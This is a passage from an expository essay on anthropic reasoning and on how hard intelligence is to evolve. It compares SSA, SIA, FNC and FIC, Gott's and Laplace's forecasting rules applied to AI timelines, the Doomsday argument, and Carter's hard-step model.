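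Both examples weaken the objection but give little reason to think that SIA's answer about intelligence is right. Neal tries to give one by imagining what he calls companion observers. Suppose that a few intelligent beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star, whatever is happening on its planets. The beings in our Sun can treat Earth, the nearest planet with life, as a random pick. When they find humans there, their probability that $p$ exceeds 0.1 rises from 1/30 to 0.9. They then exchange information with us. Both sides now know the same things, yet a human who uses SSA with a reference class of planet-dwellers stays at 1/30, while a human who uses SIA agrees with the star-beings.

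People who use SSA can restore agreement by putting humans and star-beings in one reference class, but their conclusion about $p$ then depends on how many star-beings there are. Both sides conclude that human existence is no evidence if star-beings are a small minority of all observers, and strong evidence if they are the great majority. It is hard to see why the number of star-beings should affect an estimate of how easily intelligence evolves on planets. A defender of SSA could still deny that the two sides must agree, since the human also knows that they are the human in the conversation. That reply seems possible but rather hard to accept, because we normally expect people who have shared all their evidence to reach the same view of the facts.

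The test supports SIA only where theories assign the universe the same size but different densities of observers, as Hard and Non-hard Intelligence do. If instead one theory predicts $10^{24}$ galaxies and another $10^{12}$, the star-beings face the same presumptuous conclusion as we do, and their position makes it no more reasonable. Neal leaves that version unresolved, partly because nobody has a good basis for prior beliefs about the size of the universe.

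Even when applied to density, SIA gives an uncomfortable result in one of Neal's own examples. Someone calculates the number of Earth-like planets in the galaxy and gets a thousand using Newton's theory of gravity, then a billion using Einstein's. Allowing for mistakes, they consider the two answers equally likely. Under SIA, they should then raise the odds of a billion by a factor of a million without checking the arithmetic. Neal replies that no single factor needs to be large if seeing no other civilisations limits how dense they can be. He models one factor, such as the chance that multicellular life evolves, with an average estimate of 0.111. The preference for observers raises this average to 0.137 if civilisations never interfere with each other, and leaves it at 0.111 if there is plenty of room for interference. This helps with claims about individual factors, but less with $p$, the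 product of many such factors, which still moves towards the highest value our observations allow.

Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, finds the arguments for SIA flawed or at best inconclusive. Many people adopted SIA to escape the Doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity probably won't last very long. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reply to the physicist Ken Olum, who used SIA this way. They argue that his defence of SIA fails, and that one can reject the Doomsday argument without it.

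### Conditioning on everything one remembers

Neal prefers to avoid both assumptions. In his Full Non-Indexical Conditioning (FNC), a person uses all their evidence, including every detail of their memories, but treats it only as the fact that someone with those memories exists. They leave out the information that they are that someone, which is called indexical information.

He illustrates this with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, each number equally likely. Every subject flips a coin three times in a separate room, and one of them gets heads, tails, tails. This person should use everything they remember as evidence, including their hair colour, their school and their opinion of rice pudding, and not only the fact that some subject got that sequence, which was fairly likely anyway with many subjects. The chance that any given subject matches all this is tiny, so the chance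 that someone does is proportional to the number of subjects. Twenty subjects are then 20 times as probable as one. The person would get the same answer by reasoning that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit them.

Let $\epsilon$ be the tiny chance that a planet with observers produces someone with exactly one's own memories. With $N$ living planets, the chance that such a person exists somewhere is about $Np\epsilon$. Because this is proportional to $p$, FNC agrees with SIA, though it needs no reference class. The probability that $p > 0.1$ rises to 0.9, before accounting for the absence of visible alien civilizations.

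The approximation breaks down if the universe is so large that it probably contains duplicates of the same person. Neal estimates that this would take a universe around $10^{30{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ times larger than the part we can observe, assuming that each neuron stores just one bit. A universe with $10^{1000}$ living planets, enough for somebody to exist if Hard Intelligence is true, is far smaller than that. FNC therefore counts against Hard Intelligence by the full factor of $10^{1000}$ even in a universe of that size.

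In an infinite universe, someone with one's exact memories exists whatever $p$ is, so FNC gives no update on $p$. This is a realistic concern, because many cosmologists favour theories on which the universe is infinite. Neal's interim solution is to ignore infinity, as everyone does in daily life, because he doubts that the difference between an extremely large universe and an infinite one should affect inferences about our own neighbourhood.

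The post *Anthropics* argues that FNC is also inconsistent over time when people may have duplicates. Suppose there is either one copy of a person or a hundred identical ones, with equal probability. Somebody with their memories exists in both cases, so the odds are even at first. Each copy then flips a coin 20 times. Whatever sequence a copy sees, someone was about 100 times more likely to see it if there were a hundred copies, so the probability of a hundred copies rises to 0.99. The copies could have predicted this rise before flipping, and a sound method should not leave people with beliefs they already know they will revise in a particular direction. People whose memories are unique don't face this problem, so its importance depends on how seriously one takes very large universes.

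### Adding the chance of being selected

Brewer and colleagues reject FNC because it lets an observer conclude too much about the universe. Their reasoner, Alice, could spend her whole life in a jail cell and still conclude that life almost certainly exists on many planets in the Milky Way. Their alternative, Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC), takes up an idea that Neal mentions in passing. It uses both the fact that Alice exists and the fact that she is the observer whose data one has. They compare this to a computer simulation that may produce living beings. If it produces any, the program picks one at random and reports that being's details.

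The likelihood is the chance that Alice exists multiplied by the chance that she is the one selected, given that she exists:

$$P(\text{exists and selected}) = P(\text{exists}) \times P(\text{selected} \mid \text{exists}).$$

Suppose the universe contains $M$ observers, each with a tiny chance $\epsilon$ of being Alice in every detail. Her chance of existing is $\epsilon M$, and her chance of being the one selected is $1/M$. Whenever there is at least one observer, the product is

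$$\epsilon M \times \frac{1}{M} = \epsilon.$$

The number of observers cancels because a larger population gives Alice more chances to exist and makes it less likely that the program picks her. If there are no observers, the likelihood is zero. All that remains is the chance that anyone exists at all. With $N$ sites where life could start, a chance $\theta$ of life at each, and a chance $p$ that life leads to observers, this gives

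$$P(\text{exists and selected}) = \epsilon\left[1-(1-\theta p)^N\right].$$

When $N\theta p$ is much larger than 1, the bracket is practically 1 and Alice learns nothing about $p$, the same result as under SSA.

*Antropocentric Bias*, a sceptical preprint, objects to all reasoning of this kind on the grounds that it is unconnected to selection effects as statisticians understand them. Wald's bullet holes came from a real process that kept some aircraft out of the sample, but no such process drew Alice from a pool. Brewer and colleagues reply, in effect, that equal probabilities don't require a physical lottery. A game-show contestant facing three closed doors can give each a probability of 1/3 without supposing that anyone placed the prize at random. This seems a fair defence of using equal probabilities, though it leaves open which beings belong in the pool.

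### Does the reference class matter?

Neal shows why SSA depends on the choice of reference class. Let $C$ be the number of observers in the class and $D$ the number who share one's evidence. Under SSA, the likelihood of a hypothesis is $D/C$, which changes with the class. SIA multiplies this by $C$, leaving $D$, so any class that includes everyone who could share one's evidence gives the same result.

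Brewer and colleagues claim that the choice of class does no harm in FIC either, as long as the class is large enough for the question. In their example, Alice was born in Wales and doesn't know the population of Wales or the United States. The likelihood of her data is the Welsh share of the two populations combined. If she initially gave Wales a probability of 1/2 of being the more populous country, she should now raise it to 3/4. Widening the class to the United Kingdom and North America changes the denominator. But the Welsh share of this larger population equals the Welsh share of the United Kingdom times the British share of the whole, and Alice's birth in Wales still favours a high value of each. Her conclusions go wrong if the class is too small. For example, to learn what proportion of British people are Welsh, she needs a class at least as large as the United Kingdom.

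This works for populations that certainly exist. It works less well for the difficulty of intelligence. Suppose the class is all living things, bacteria included. Each living planet has about $B$ organisms, and $B$ hardly depends on whether a few of them are intelligent. The total is then $N\theta B$. If a planet that produces observers has $m$ of them, Alice's chance of existing is about $N\theta p m\epsilon$. Multiplying by her chance of selection gives

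$$N\theta p m\epsilon \times \frac{1}{N\theta B} = \frac{m\epsilon}{B}\,p.$$

This likelihood is proportional to $p$. Changing the class from conscious observers to living things therefore takes Alice from almost no update to the full update, which raises the probability that $p$ exceeds 0.1 from 1/30 to 0.9. If we widen the class again to include all the rocks on all $N$ sites, the likelihood becomes proportional to $\theta p$, so Alice's existence is also evidence that life starts easily. She still has no reason to favour a larger universe, because $N$ cancels.

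The condition about size does not rescue the claim either. Asking what share of British people are Welsh requires a class that covers all of Britain, so asking what share of living planets produce observers would seem to require one that covers all living planets. By that standard, the class of conscious observers was too small. Brewer and colleagues could answer that bacteria cannot reason about their own existence. They do describe the selection step as uncertainty about which observer is using a program to analyse their memories, which no bacterium does. But they also say that a reference class has no necessary connection with consciousness and could consist of rocks. They offer intuitive arguments for their claim and leave the formal theory for later. The claim looks sound when Alice is comparing groups that all contain observers, as in their treatment of the Doomsday argument and of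 different types of star, but for the difficulty of intelligence, the choice of class largely determines the answer.

### Life on Earth as old evidence

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, reaches an optimistic answer without relying on SIA, although the paper concerns the origin of life (abiogenesis) and not intelligence. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that, because of the selection effect, life on Earth cannot show that abiogenesis is easy. Whitmire replies that Carter mishandles old evidence, meaning facts already known when someone tests a hypothesis. If known facts always had a probability of 1, they could never support any hypothesis. Someone who had just seen a coin land heads three times would have to call that result certain whether or not the coin was fair. The remedy is to ask how probable the evidence was before it came about, which is 1/8 for three heads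 with a fair coin.

Whitmire therefore considers how probable life on Earth was before it began, when he argues Earth was a typical planet of its kind. If abiogenesis usually takes much less time than a planet stays habitable, the probability that life would start here was close to 1. If it usually takes much longer, the probability was some smaller number $\epsilon$ (not Alice's $\epsilon$), which he takes to be below 1/10. He leaves out the cases in between because abiogenesis depends on chemistry and habitability depends mostly on the Sun, and timescales from unrelated physics rarely agree to within a factor of ten. As a check, he found that only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides have half-lives within a factor of ten of one year. If both hypotheses start with equal probability, the probability of fast abiogenesis, given that life did start here, is $1/(1+\epsilon)$. He reports this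 as over 0.91, although $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives 0.909.

Whitmire supports the method with an analogy. A couple's chance of conceiving in a year is about 0.85 without contraception and 0.01 with it. Someone who starts out with no idea whether their parents used contraception should be 99% sure, given that they exist, that their parents did not. Every rule discussed here gives that result, because couples of both kinds live in the same world and most people are born to couples who conceive easily. But Whitmire's two hypotheses about abiogenesis describe different worlds. He also gives a closer version of the analogy, in which conception is either easy for all humans or hard for all of them. Even if it were hard, some people would exist as long as enough couples tried, and all of those people would find that their parents had succeeded.

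Whitmire is right that old evidence can count, but this does not remove the selection effect. Observers learn that life began on the planet where they live. Before there was any life, the probability of this was the probability that observers would arise somewhere, which in a large universe is close to 1 under both hypotheses. One can therefore follow his advice exactly and still reach Carter's answer. Whitmire instead uses the probability for one particular planet, as if someone had chosen Earth in advance, but we are discussing Earth because we live on it. His likelihood is the existence term without the selection term, as in FNC, so accepting his conclusion requires accepting something close to SIA. He mentions SIA as a possible further argument for fast abiogenesis but calls it controversial.

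### What each rule implies for difficulty

The table uses the same prior over powers of ten as before and assumes a universe large enough to contain observers somewhere even at the lowest value of $p$. It doesn't account for how late we evolved or for the lack of any sign of other civilizations.

| Rule | Probability that $p$ exceeds 0.1 |
|---|---|
| No update | 0.033 |
| SSA, class of evolved observers | 0.033 |
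| SIA | 0.9 |
| FNC, universe without duplicate observers | 0.9 |
| FNC, infinite universe | 0.033 |
| FIC, class of conscious observers | 0.033 |
| FIC, class of all living things | 0.9 |
| Whitmire's method, applied to intelligence | 0.9 |

Philosophers have not settled which rule is right, and Shulman and Bostrom recommend considering the results of both SSA and SIA. A crude way to do this is to average them. Someone who gives SIA even a 10% chance of being right would move from 0.033 to about 0.12, and someone evenly split would reach 0.47. Averaging does much less to rule out extreme difficulty. Someone evenly split between the rules who started with a probability of one half for Hard Intelligence would still give it one quarter. To go much lower, they would need either a strong reason to reject SSA or evidence about Earth beyond the fact that we are here.

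## Copernican arguments: treating our place and time as typical

Copernican arguments use Earth's location and our moment in history as further evidence. They assume that our place or time is typical of some larger set, just as the Sun turned out to be an ordinary star. Arguments from place bear on $p$, the fraction of planets with life that produce general intelligence. Arguments from time bear on how much longer a process will continue, and people have used them to forecast machine intelligence. The two kinds need different assumptions, so one can fail while the other holds.

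### Typical places

The principle of mediocrity is to treat Earth as ordinary unless there is evidence that it is special. Westby and Conselice (2020), in *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Intelligent Life*, use it to estimate how many civilisations in our Galaxy are sending out signals now. They assume that life starts on every suitable planet and always becomes intelligent, on roughly Earth's schedule. In the weak version, intelligence can arise at any time after the planet's star is 5 billion years old. In the strong version, it arises when the star is between 4.5 and 5.5 billion years old.

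The strictest form of the strong version starts with the Galaxy's 250 billion or so stars. About 1.5% are the right age, 19% of those have a rocky planet at a suitable distance, and half of what remains are at least as rich in heavy elements as the Sun. That leaves about 355 million planets, each of which hosts one civilisation at some point in a window of a billion years. If civilisations send signals for 100 years, which is about how long ours has done so, the number active now is

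$$N \approx 3.55 \times 10^{8} \times \frac{100}{10^{9}} \approx 36.$$

With uncertainty in the astronomy, the range is 4 to 211. The weak version, with a looser requirement for heavy elements, gives 928.

None of these ranges includes uncertainty about biology. If life always starts but only a fraction $p$ of planets with life produce intelligence, the estimate becomes $36p$. For $p$ = 1/1,000, about one galaxy in 28 would have a civilisation sending signals at any given time. Westby and Conselice set $p$ to 1, so their calculation can't show whether intelligence is hard to evolve. They call 36 a minimum because civilisations may last longer than 100 years, but they also say that their method gives an upper limit on the number of planets with intelligent life. Because both the lifetime and $p$ are unknown, the true number could be higher or lower than 36.

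Westby and Conselice defend the assumption by saying there is no evidence that Earth is special, and that evolution on Earth has often produced similar traits independently. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, gives a more careful reason for trusting the Copernican principle in astronomy. Of all the places where intelligent observers could be, only a few are special, so any given observer is probably somewhere ordinary. This reasoning supports treating Earth as typical of planets with observers, but Westby and Conselice need it to be typical of all suitable planets, so the selection effect is still a problem.

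Their results also make us look somewhat unusual. Star formation in the Galaxy peaked about 10 billion years ago, so on their assumptions civilisations were most common about 5 billion years ago, well before ours. They suggest that later stars may suit life better because they contain more heavy elements. They also suggest testing the assumption by searching for other civilisations. Finding none within about 7,000 light-years would mean that either civilisations usually last much less than 2,000 years or intelligence does not automatically follow on a suitable planet.

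### Typical moments

Gott applied the same idea to time. He said he thought of it in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old (quoted by the physicist Carlton Caves in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, 2000). He had no reason to think he was there at a special moment, so he gave himself a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's existence. If he was, the Wall would last for another one-third to three times its current age, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, within that range.

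The general rule takes only a few lines to derive. Let $t$ be the age of something when one observes it, $T$ its total duration, and $r = t/T$ the fraction that has already passed. If the moment of observation is random, $r$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a 95% chance of lying between 1/40 and 39/40. The remaining time is

$$T - t = t\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right),$$

which equals $39t$ when $r$ = 1/40 and $t/39$ when $r$ = 39/40. With 95% confidence, then, the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. The chance that it lasts more than $Y$ times as long as the past is $1/(1+Y)$, so there are even odds that the thing will at least double its age. For our species, which is about 200,000 years old, Gott predicted between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

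Researchers usually date the field of AI from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. By 2026 they had worked for 70 years without building a general intelligence, setting aside disputes about whether some recent system already qualifies. With 95% confidence, Gott's rule gives a further wait of between 1.8 and 2,730 years, with even odds of success within 70. The rule hardly limits difficulty, measured here by how long engineers have to wait, and very long waits are likely enough that the average is infinite.

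### Counting failed years

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession uses the same record without assuming a random moment of observation. Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. For AI, treat each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance $q$ of success, and begin by considering every value of $q$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-q)^n$, which makes the posterior density $(n+1)(1-q)^n$. The chance of success in the next year is the average of $q$ under this posterior:

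$$\int_0^1 q\,(n+1)(1-q)^n\,dq = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

After 70 failures this is 1/72. The chance of a further $m$ years without success is

$$\frac{71}{72} \times \frac{72}{73} \times \cdots = \frac{71}{71+m},$$

which falls to one half after 71 years. Gott's rule gives $70/(70+m)$, so the two forecasts are practically the same. They agree because an even spread over $q$ is not as neutral as it looks. Before any trials, it implies that the chance of waiting longer than $n$ years is $1/(n+1)$, so each doubling of a long wait roughly halves the chance of exceeding it. Gott's rule has the same property.

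Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), points out that this prior gives absurd results when applied in 1956. It would have given general machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. A forecaster who starts far too optimistic will still be too optimistic after 70 failures, because only the failures lower the estimate.

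### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson's remedy is to choose the first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success in the first year of trying, from general knowledge about research. One can picture a prior as a set of imaginary trials that took place before the real ones. Laplace's prior is equivalent to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. After 70 real failures there is one success in 370 trials, so the chance for the next year is 1/370. With a first-trial probability of $1/N$ and $v$ imaginary successes, the chance after $n$ failures is

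$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}.$$

Under Laplace's rule, 70 years of failure reduce the yearly chance of success from 1/2 to 1/72. Under Davidson's, they reduce it from 1/300 to 1/370, or by about a fifth, and the cumulative chance of success reaches 50% after another 369 years. Almost all of this pessimism comes from what one believed in 1956 rather than from the failures since.

Davidson takes 1/300 as his central value, within a preferred range of 1/1,000 to 1/100. He reaches it by comparing AI with other kinds of project, including 11 ambitious goals pursued by serious scientific fields, with a median completion time of 75 years. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and thinks others could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

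In March 2021 he estimated an 8% probability that general machine intelligence would exist by the end of 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% probability that it would exist by 2100. He defined it as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Counting trials only by calendar year gave 4% by 2036. His combined estimate of 8% was higher because he also counted trials by researchers' working time and by computing power, both of which were growing fast.

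These figures are now of historical interest. Davidson deliberately left out any evidence of how close AI systems had come to general intelligence, and forecasters now argue in large part about the systems built since then. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, the central estimates from prediction markets and from forecasts based on computing power were in the 2030s.

### Why age alone predicts little

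Caves (2008), in a follow-up also called *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's derivation fails once we know the thing's age. About half of a large group of dogs will be in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't mean a particular 14-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 28.

His mathematical argument starts with a prior $w(T)$ for how long things of this kind last. Given a total duration $T$, a random observation is equally likely to fall at any age up to $T$, which contributes a factor of $1/T$. But something that lasts twice as long is also twice as likely to be in progress when one happens to look, which contributes a factor of $T$. The two cancel:

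$$w(T) \times T \times \frac{1}{T} = w(T), \qquad T > t.$$

Learning the age therefore only rules out durations shorter than that age. The prior determines everything else, and the Copernican premise no longer affects the result. Gott's formula is correct only if $w(T)$ is proportional to $1/T^2$, the prior that contains no time scale. Caves accepts this prior when one can't identify any relevant time scale.

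In 1999 Caves also collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs over ten years old, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that it would die before doubling its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of doubling its age, so he should have expected to gain $3,000 overall. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by 2008, and none had doubled its age.

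*Space Longevity* reports that the 95% interval from Gott's rule was right for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, with one case still undecided. This is a success for the rule, but Caves would expect it too, because the sample included leaders at every stage of their time in office. Predictions that are too short for new leaders and too long for established ones can balance out across such a sample.

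AI is a single case whose age is known, so whether Gott's rule applies depends on whether anything is known about the relevant time scales. Davidson's median of 75 years for ambitious scientific goals and the growth rate of computing power are both loose guides, but they provide some information that Gott's rule does not use.

### The start date, the trial and the moment of asking

Counting from 1956 is also a choice. One might start with the Industrial Revolution, when people began to automate work on a large scale. One could also argue that earlier failures reflect a lack of hardware and start around 2000, when, by some estimates, computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable. The table shows the forecasts from 2026.

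| Counting from | Gott: even odds after | Laplace: chance next year | Davidson's 1/300: chance next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 226 years | 1/228 | 1/526 |
| 1956 | 70 years | 1/72 | 1/370 |
| 2000 | 26 years | 1/28 | 1/326 |

Moving the start date changes Laplace's figure by a factor of eight but Davidson's by only 1.6. Davidson's figure depends more on the first-trial probability. Counting from 1956, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives a chance of 1/170 for next year, and 1/1,000 gives 1/1,070.

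The choice of trial raises a similar problem. Under Laplace's rule, the probability of success within the first ten years is 99% if each trial lasts a month, 91% if it lasts a year, and 83% if it lasts two years. Davidson avoids this by first fixing the chance of success over some period, say 10% in 20 years, and then working out the chance per trial. After 70 years without success, the length of a trial hardly matters even under Laplace's rule, since the chance of success in the next year is 1/71 with monthly trials and 1/72 with yearly ones. What counts as a trial can still change the result a great deal. In Davidson's first calculations with Laplace's prior, the probability of success by 2036 rose from 20% to 71% when each researcher's year of work counted as a trial.

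A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, objects that there is no clear-cut first trial, so its probability means nothing. Davidson answers that trials are only a convenient way to describe a spread of belief about how much effort success will take. He concedes that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. To test how much this matters, he built models in which several steps have to succeed in order. In these models, the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, they agree with his simple model to within a factor of two, because none of the models includes information about how many steps remain. Someone who thinks they know how many remain has a good reason to depart from all of these figures.

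Another objection to Gott's rule is that people are more likely to ask about AI at some times than at others. A comment on the *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* notes that interest in the question has probably grown as the field has advanced. If the number of people asking doubles every five years until someone succeeds, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so in the last five years. A randomly chosen asker should then put even odds on success within five years, rather than within 70 years as Gott's rule implies. This forecast is no better founded than Gott's, since it assumes that the growth continues until someone succeeds. Both forecasts assume that the observer is typical, but Gott's treats the present as a random year while the other treats the asker as a random person, and this changes the estimate by a factor of 14.

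### Typical observers

The Doomsday argument is also based on sampling people, with one's place in the order of all human births taken as random. Suppose about 50 billion people have been born so far, and one theory predicts 100 billion births in all while another predicts 100 trillion. Under SSA, the rule of reasoning as if one were a random member of one's reference class, the chance of having one's particular birth rank is a thousand times higher on the first theory. The odds in favor of the smaller total therefore rise by a factor of a thousand.

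Brewer and colleagues reach the same result with their own rule, Full Indexical Conditioning. The likelihood of a total of $N$ births is proportional to $1/N$ for any $N$ at or above one's own birth rank. They regard this as a mild preference for smaller totals, which good evidence about the future could outweigh. They also note that one can run the argument for several groups at once. Counting all members of the genus *Homo*, or all mammals, gives a higher birth rank and so a more optimistic forecast for the larger group.

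Neal rejects the factor of $1/N$ partly because it would require the last survivor of a catastrophe, who comes first if births are counted backwards, to favour the view that few people had lived before her. Brewer and colleagues accept this implication. They reply that she would know far more about past populations than we know about future ones, and that any statistical method can mislead someone with unusual data. This seems to be a sound defence of the method, but it also shows that the Doomsday argument should carry little weight once there is any other evidence.

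SIA, which gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers, multiplies the likelihood by $N$ and so cancels the Doomsday argument. Caves's factor of $T$ cancels Gott's argument in much the same way. His factor is hard to dispute for a dog or a wall, because things that last longer are more likely to exist when somebody looks. Supporters of SSA and SIA disagree about whether a larger human population likewise makes one's own existence more likely.

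Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. Pereira expects that if people built one conscious machine that surpassed the cleverest human by as much as that human surpasses a mouse, many more would follow. Together, these machines would have most of the conscious experience that ever occurs. But we should expect our own experience to be typical, and it is human, so such machines probably never have most of it. Pereira concludes that people will probably never build them.

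Animals pose a problem for this argument because they vastly outnumber humans and many of them are probably conscious, which would make the typical conscious being on Earth non-human. Pereira responds by weighting each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it, so that one human counts for many mice. There is no agreed way to measure the size of a mind, but Pereira suggests a quantity from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, as one possible measure.

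For example, suppose there is an even chance that such machines will exist, and that if they do, 99.9% of all experience will be theirs. The chance that a random sample of experience is human is 0.001 if the machines exist and 1 if they don't (ignoring animals), so the probability that they will exist falls from 50% to about 0.1%. SIA restores the 50%, because there is a thousand times as much experience in the world with the machines.

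Some people also object that future minds can't affect what we should expect now, because they don't exist yet. Pereira answers with an example from the philosopher John Leslie. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. A recipient who doesn't know which century it is should bet on the later one, even though the later people may not have been born yet. This shows that it can be reasonable to treat yourself as a random sample from people across time when their numbers are fixed. But the number of future superintelligent minds isn't fixed, and the dispute is about whether there will be any.

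Even if the argument succeeds, it is not evidence that superintelligence is difficult to engineer, because people might decide not to build it or die out first, and the argument wouldn't apply to a machine with no conscious experience. Pereira does conclude that evolution fairly commonly produces human-level intelligence on planets with animals, since otherwise hardly any experience in the universe would be human. As with Full Indexical Conditioning, this conclusion depends on the choice of reference class, and it follows only if the class includes animals.

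### Our star

The Sun gives a more concrete test of typicality. It is a G-type star, whereas most stars are M dwarfs, which are smaller, dimmer and much longer-lived. If $N_G$ observers live around G-type stars and $N_M$ around M dwarfs, Brewer and colleagues give the likelihood of finding ourselves where we are as

$$\frac{N_G}{N_G + N_M}.$$

This counts against theories on which the great majority of observers live around M dwarfs, though the two numbers could still be similar. The formula counts individuals rather than civilisations, so G-type stars might have more populous civilisations. Gott similarly infers that humans probably outnumber the median intelligent species, since a random observer is more likely to belong to a large population than a small one.

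We can apply the test to Westby and Conselice's assumption that all suitable planets are equally likely to produce intelligence. They consider it almost certain that the nearest civilisation orbits an M dwarf, but the figures they use place only about 73% of suitable planets around M dwarfs. The other 27% orbit F-, G- and K-type stars, a group that includes the Sun. If civilisations are about equally populous, finding ourselves in the smaller group multiplies the odds that M dwarfs have no observers by a little under four. The factor would be larger if we also counted future observers, because M dwarfs will far outlive stars like the Sun. Brewer and colleagues add that our living 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang is evidence about when observers appear around G-type stars. It is evidence about M dwarfs only if we already believe that life follows similar timetables around both.

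Our star is therefore weak evidence about where observers are most common, and almost no evidence about $p$. If intelligence were $10^{20}$ times rarer around every type of star, $N_G$ and $N_M$ would fall by the same factor and their ratio would not change.

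## The hard-step argument that intelligence is rare

The dates of events in Earth's history are better evidence about $p$ than the type of star Earth orbits. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, and the Sun, which brightens as it ages, will probably make Earth too hot for complex life in about a billion years. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, argued from such dates that intelligence is rare even on planets as favourable as ours. Here, intelligence is difficult if $p$ is small, and a single evolutionary step is difficult if it takes a long time to occur on average.

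### Three times

Carter compares three lengths of time. The first is $\bar{t}$, the average time evolution would need to produce observers on a planet like Earth if the planet stayed habitable forever. The second is $t_e$, the time it took on Earth, which he puts at about 4 billion years. The third is the habitable window $T$, for which he uses the Sun's hydrogen-burning lifetime, about 10 billion years. Nobody can calculate $\bar{t}$ from biology, so Carter asks what $t_e$ and $T$ imply about it.

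If $\bar{t}$ were much shorter than $T$, observers would usually appear early in the window, and we should expect to find ourselves on a young planet. For a single random event with an average wait of 45 million years, the chance of still waiting after 4.5 billion years is $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. Carter rejects this possibility because he found it hard to think of any reason for such a delay. (Critics have since offered one, that Earth's environment was not ready any earlier.)

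Carter also sets aside the possibility that $\bar{t}$ is about equal to $T$. Evolution is slow because living things are complex, whereas stars burn slowly because gravity is weak. There is no reason for such unrelated processes to take about the same time, so he would consider this case only if there were convincing evidence against the other two. Whitmire's argument about the origin of life relies on the same reasoning.

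That leaves $\bar{t}$ much longer than $T$. Most planets then never produce observers, and evolution goes exceptionally fast on the few that do. Observers on those planets necessarily find that $t_e$ is less than $T$. They should also expect it to be a fair fraction of $T$, since evolving in the first tenth of $T$ would take even more luck than evolving within $T$ at all. Carter thinks this explains why the Sun is only about halfway through its life, a coincidence people had taken for granted.

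The dates support only part of this reasoning. Suppose intelligence depends on a single random event that must happen within 5.6 billion years, a window closer to current estimates. Among planets where the event happens in time, an arrival at 4.5 billion years is about 300 times less likely if the average wait is 560 million years than if it is far longer than the window. So Carter is right to reject short waits, provided nothing held evolution up. But the same arrival is only 1.4 times less likely if the average wait equals the window than if it is far longer. Someone who started out thinking these two cases equally likely would end up giving the longer wait a probability of only 59%. Carter is more confident than that because his prior is spread over many powers of ten, so it puts very little probability on waits near $T$.

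Carter's argument also relies on a particular way of treating our existence as evidence. In the later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) recommends treating ourselves as a random sample from comparable observers, which is the Self-Sampling Assumption. The Self-Indication Assumption instead favours an average wait of about 4.5 billion years, the "about equal" case that Carter had set aside as a coincidence.

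### How the chance grows with time

Carter's model treats evolution as a series of random steps, although natural selection isn't random. He calculates that a mutation with an advantage of about 1% can spread through a population within a few thousand generations. If selection had pushed steadily towards intelligence, evolution could have produced it tens of thousands of times faster than it did. But selection favours whatever helps in local conditions, which change unpredictably, so Carter gives each necessary change a constant chance of occurring per unit of time. The average wait is short for eyes, because even a crude light detector is useful almost anywhere, and longer for wings, because a half-formed wing is usually a burden.

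Steps with average waits much shorter than the window are almost certain to happen, so the model can ignore them. The others are hard steps. If step $i$ has an average wait $a_i$ much longer than $T$, the chance that it happens within the window is

$$1 - e^{-T/a_i} \approx \frac{T}{a_i}.$$

If $n$ hard steps have to happen in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all by time $T$ is

$$P(T) \approx \frac{T^n}{n!\,a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}.$$

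The formula includes $n!$ because only one of the $n!$ possible orders is correct. Feoli and Rampone point out in *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* that Carter's original formula omits this factor because it lets the steps happen in any order. For ten steps with average waits of 100 windows each, the probability is about $10^{-20}$ in any order and $3 \times 10^{-27}$ in a fixed order. In both cases the chance grows as $T^n$, so with five hard steps, doubling the window multiplies the chance of success by 32.

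The formula also gives the timetable on the planets that succeed. Because the window is so short compared with the average wait, a hard step is about equally likely to happen in any part of it. All possible timetables are therefore about equally likely, as if someone threw $n$ darts at random at a line of length $T$ and numbered them from left to right. The darts divide the line into $n+1$ gaps: one before the first step, one between each step and the next, and one after the last. No gap is special, so each has the same average length,

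$$\frac{T}{n+1}.$$

The average waits $a_i$ no longer appear, so a step that would normally take ten windows and one that would take a trillion leave the same average gap on the planets where both succeed. The chance that a successful planet had already finished by some earlier time $t$ is $(t/T)^n$.

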